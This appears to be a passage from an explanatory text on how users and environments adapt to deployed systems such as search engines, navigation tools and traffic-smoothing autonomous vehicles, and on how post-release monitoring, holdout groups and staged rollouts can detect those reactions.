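Trivedi and colleagues collect examples of adaptation to deployed systems, most of which don't use reinforcement learning. Search engines fit their argument best. Web spammers exploited early ranking methods, the search companies changed the methods, and the spammers adapted again. People still respond quickly to each update, using tools to track the rankings and find ways to game them.

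Other responses develop slowly. Habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps than people who find their own way, and as their skills fade they rely on the device more. Trivedi and colleagues count this as a sign of the self-undermining property, but their definition requires the response to lower the system's performance. If anything, people who can't navigate unaided are more likely to keep using the device. Autocomplete makes people's writing more uniform, which should make it easier to predict. In both cases the system can harm its users without lowering its measured performance.

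Even strong incentives to adapt don't always produce a quick response. For example, price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges often lasted for days, although traders could have profited by closing them. A small investor's trades may cause no noticeable response at all.

Adaptation can also help. Some car insurers set premiums according to how sharply customers brake and accelerate. If drivers respond by taking more care, the insurer pays fewer claims than it predicted from historical data, and the gap is negative. But when many household devices respond automatically to the same electricity price, they may all switch off and later back on together, which moves the peak in demand instead of removing it.

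Some systems are meant to change their surroundings. Dense traffic tends to form waves in which cars repeatedly stop and start. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reports field experiments on damping these waves by controlling autonomous vehicles. This works because the cars behind respond by driving more smoothly too. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), researchers put controllers trained by reinforcement learning into 100 vehicles on a Nashville motorway in November 2022, the largest field test of its kind.

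Developers of controllers for autonomous vehicles have to decide which responses from other drivers to simulate. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a single-lane simulator, so the researchers added a model of lane changing based on real data. Without it, a controller could learn to leave a long gap ahead that real drivers would move into.

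These examples show that a system's surroundings often adapt to it, but the speed of adaptation and who gains from it vary widely. As Trivedi and colleagues describe them, none of the examples compares an aggressive system with a milder one in the same setting, which would be needed to test their claim about faster adaptation.

### What monitoring can add

After release, a company can observe reactions that did not appear in its logs or trials, but it still needs a comparison to separate them from outside trends. Suppose it introduces a new delivery policy in ten of its twenty cities, chosen at random. Over the next six months, the on-time rate falls by 5 percentage points in those ten and by 4 points in the others. If the cities don't affect one another, outside causes explain about 4 points of the decline and the policy explains about 1. If the difference keeps growing, the response to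 the policy is still developing.

Large platforms do something similar with *holdout groups*, users who see none of the changes the platform is testing. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that these groups measure the cumulative effect of many experiments over a long period, and uses Facebook's holdout group for a nine-year study of advertising. But people in a holdout group still deal with friends, sellers and prices that the system may have changed. Holding out whole cities captures more of these indirect effects, but leaves fewer units to compare.

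A company that checks its results every day will eventually see a false alarm unless its statistical method accounts for repeated checks. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) offers a method that stays valid however often an analyst checks, which can help identify a bad policy early. The method assumes that each policy's value stays constant, so it isn't designed to detect a policy that starts well and gets worse as people react to it. The paper lists novelty and fatigue as reasons this assumption may fail.

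Monitoring also makes the next prediction easier. Gazi and colleagues describe practical reinforcement learning as a cycle of deployment, analysis and redeployment. Each new policy adds some of the variation that the original log lacked, especially if the company keeps a little randomness in its choices and records the probability of each action. If it switches every city at once, however, it again cannot separate the effect of the new policy from the effects of whatever else happened that month.

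Some damage is permanent by the time anyone detects it, so it makes sense to release a policy in stages. Wearing out two test robots costs less than wearing out a fleet. But a response that depends on scale may not begin until the last stage. Shops, for example, might change how they pack orders only once every robot in the country uses the policy.
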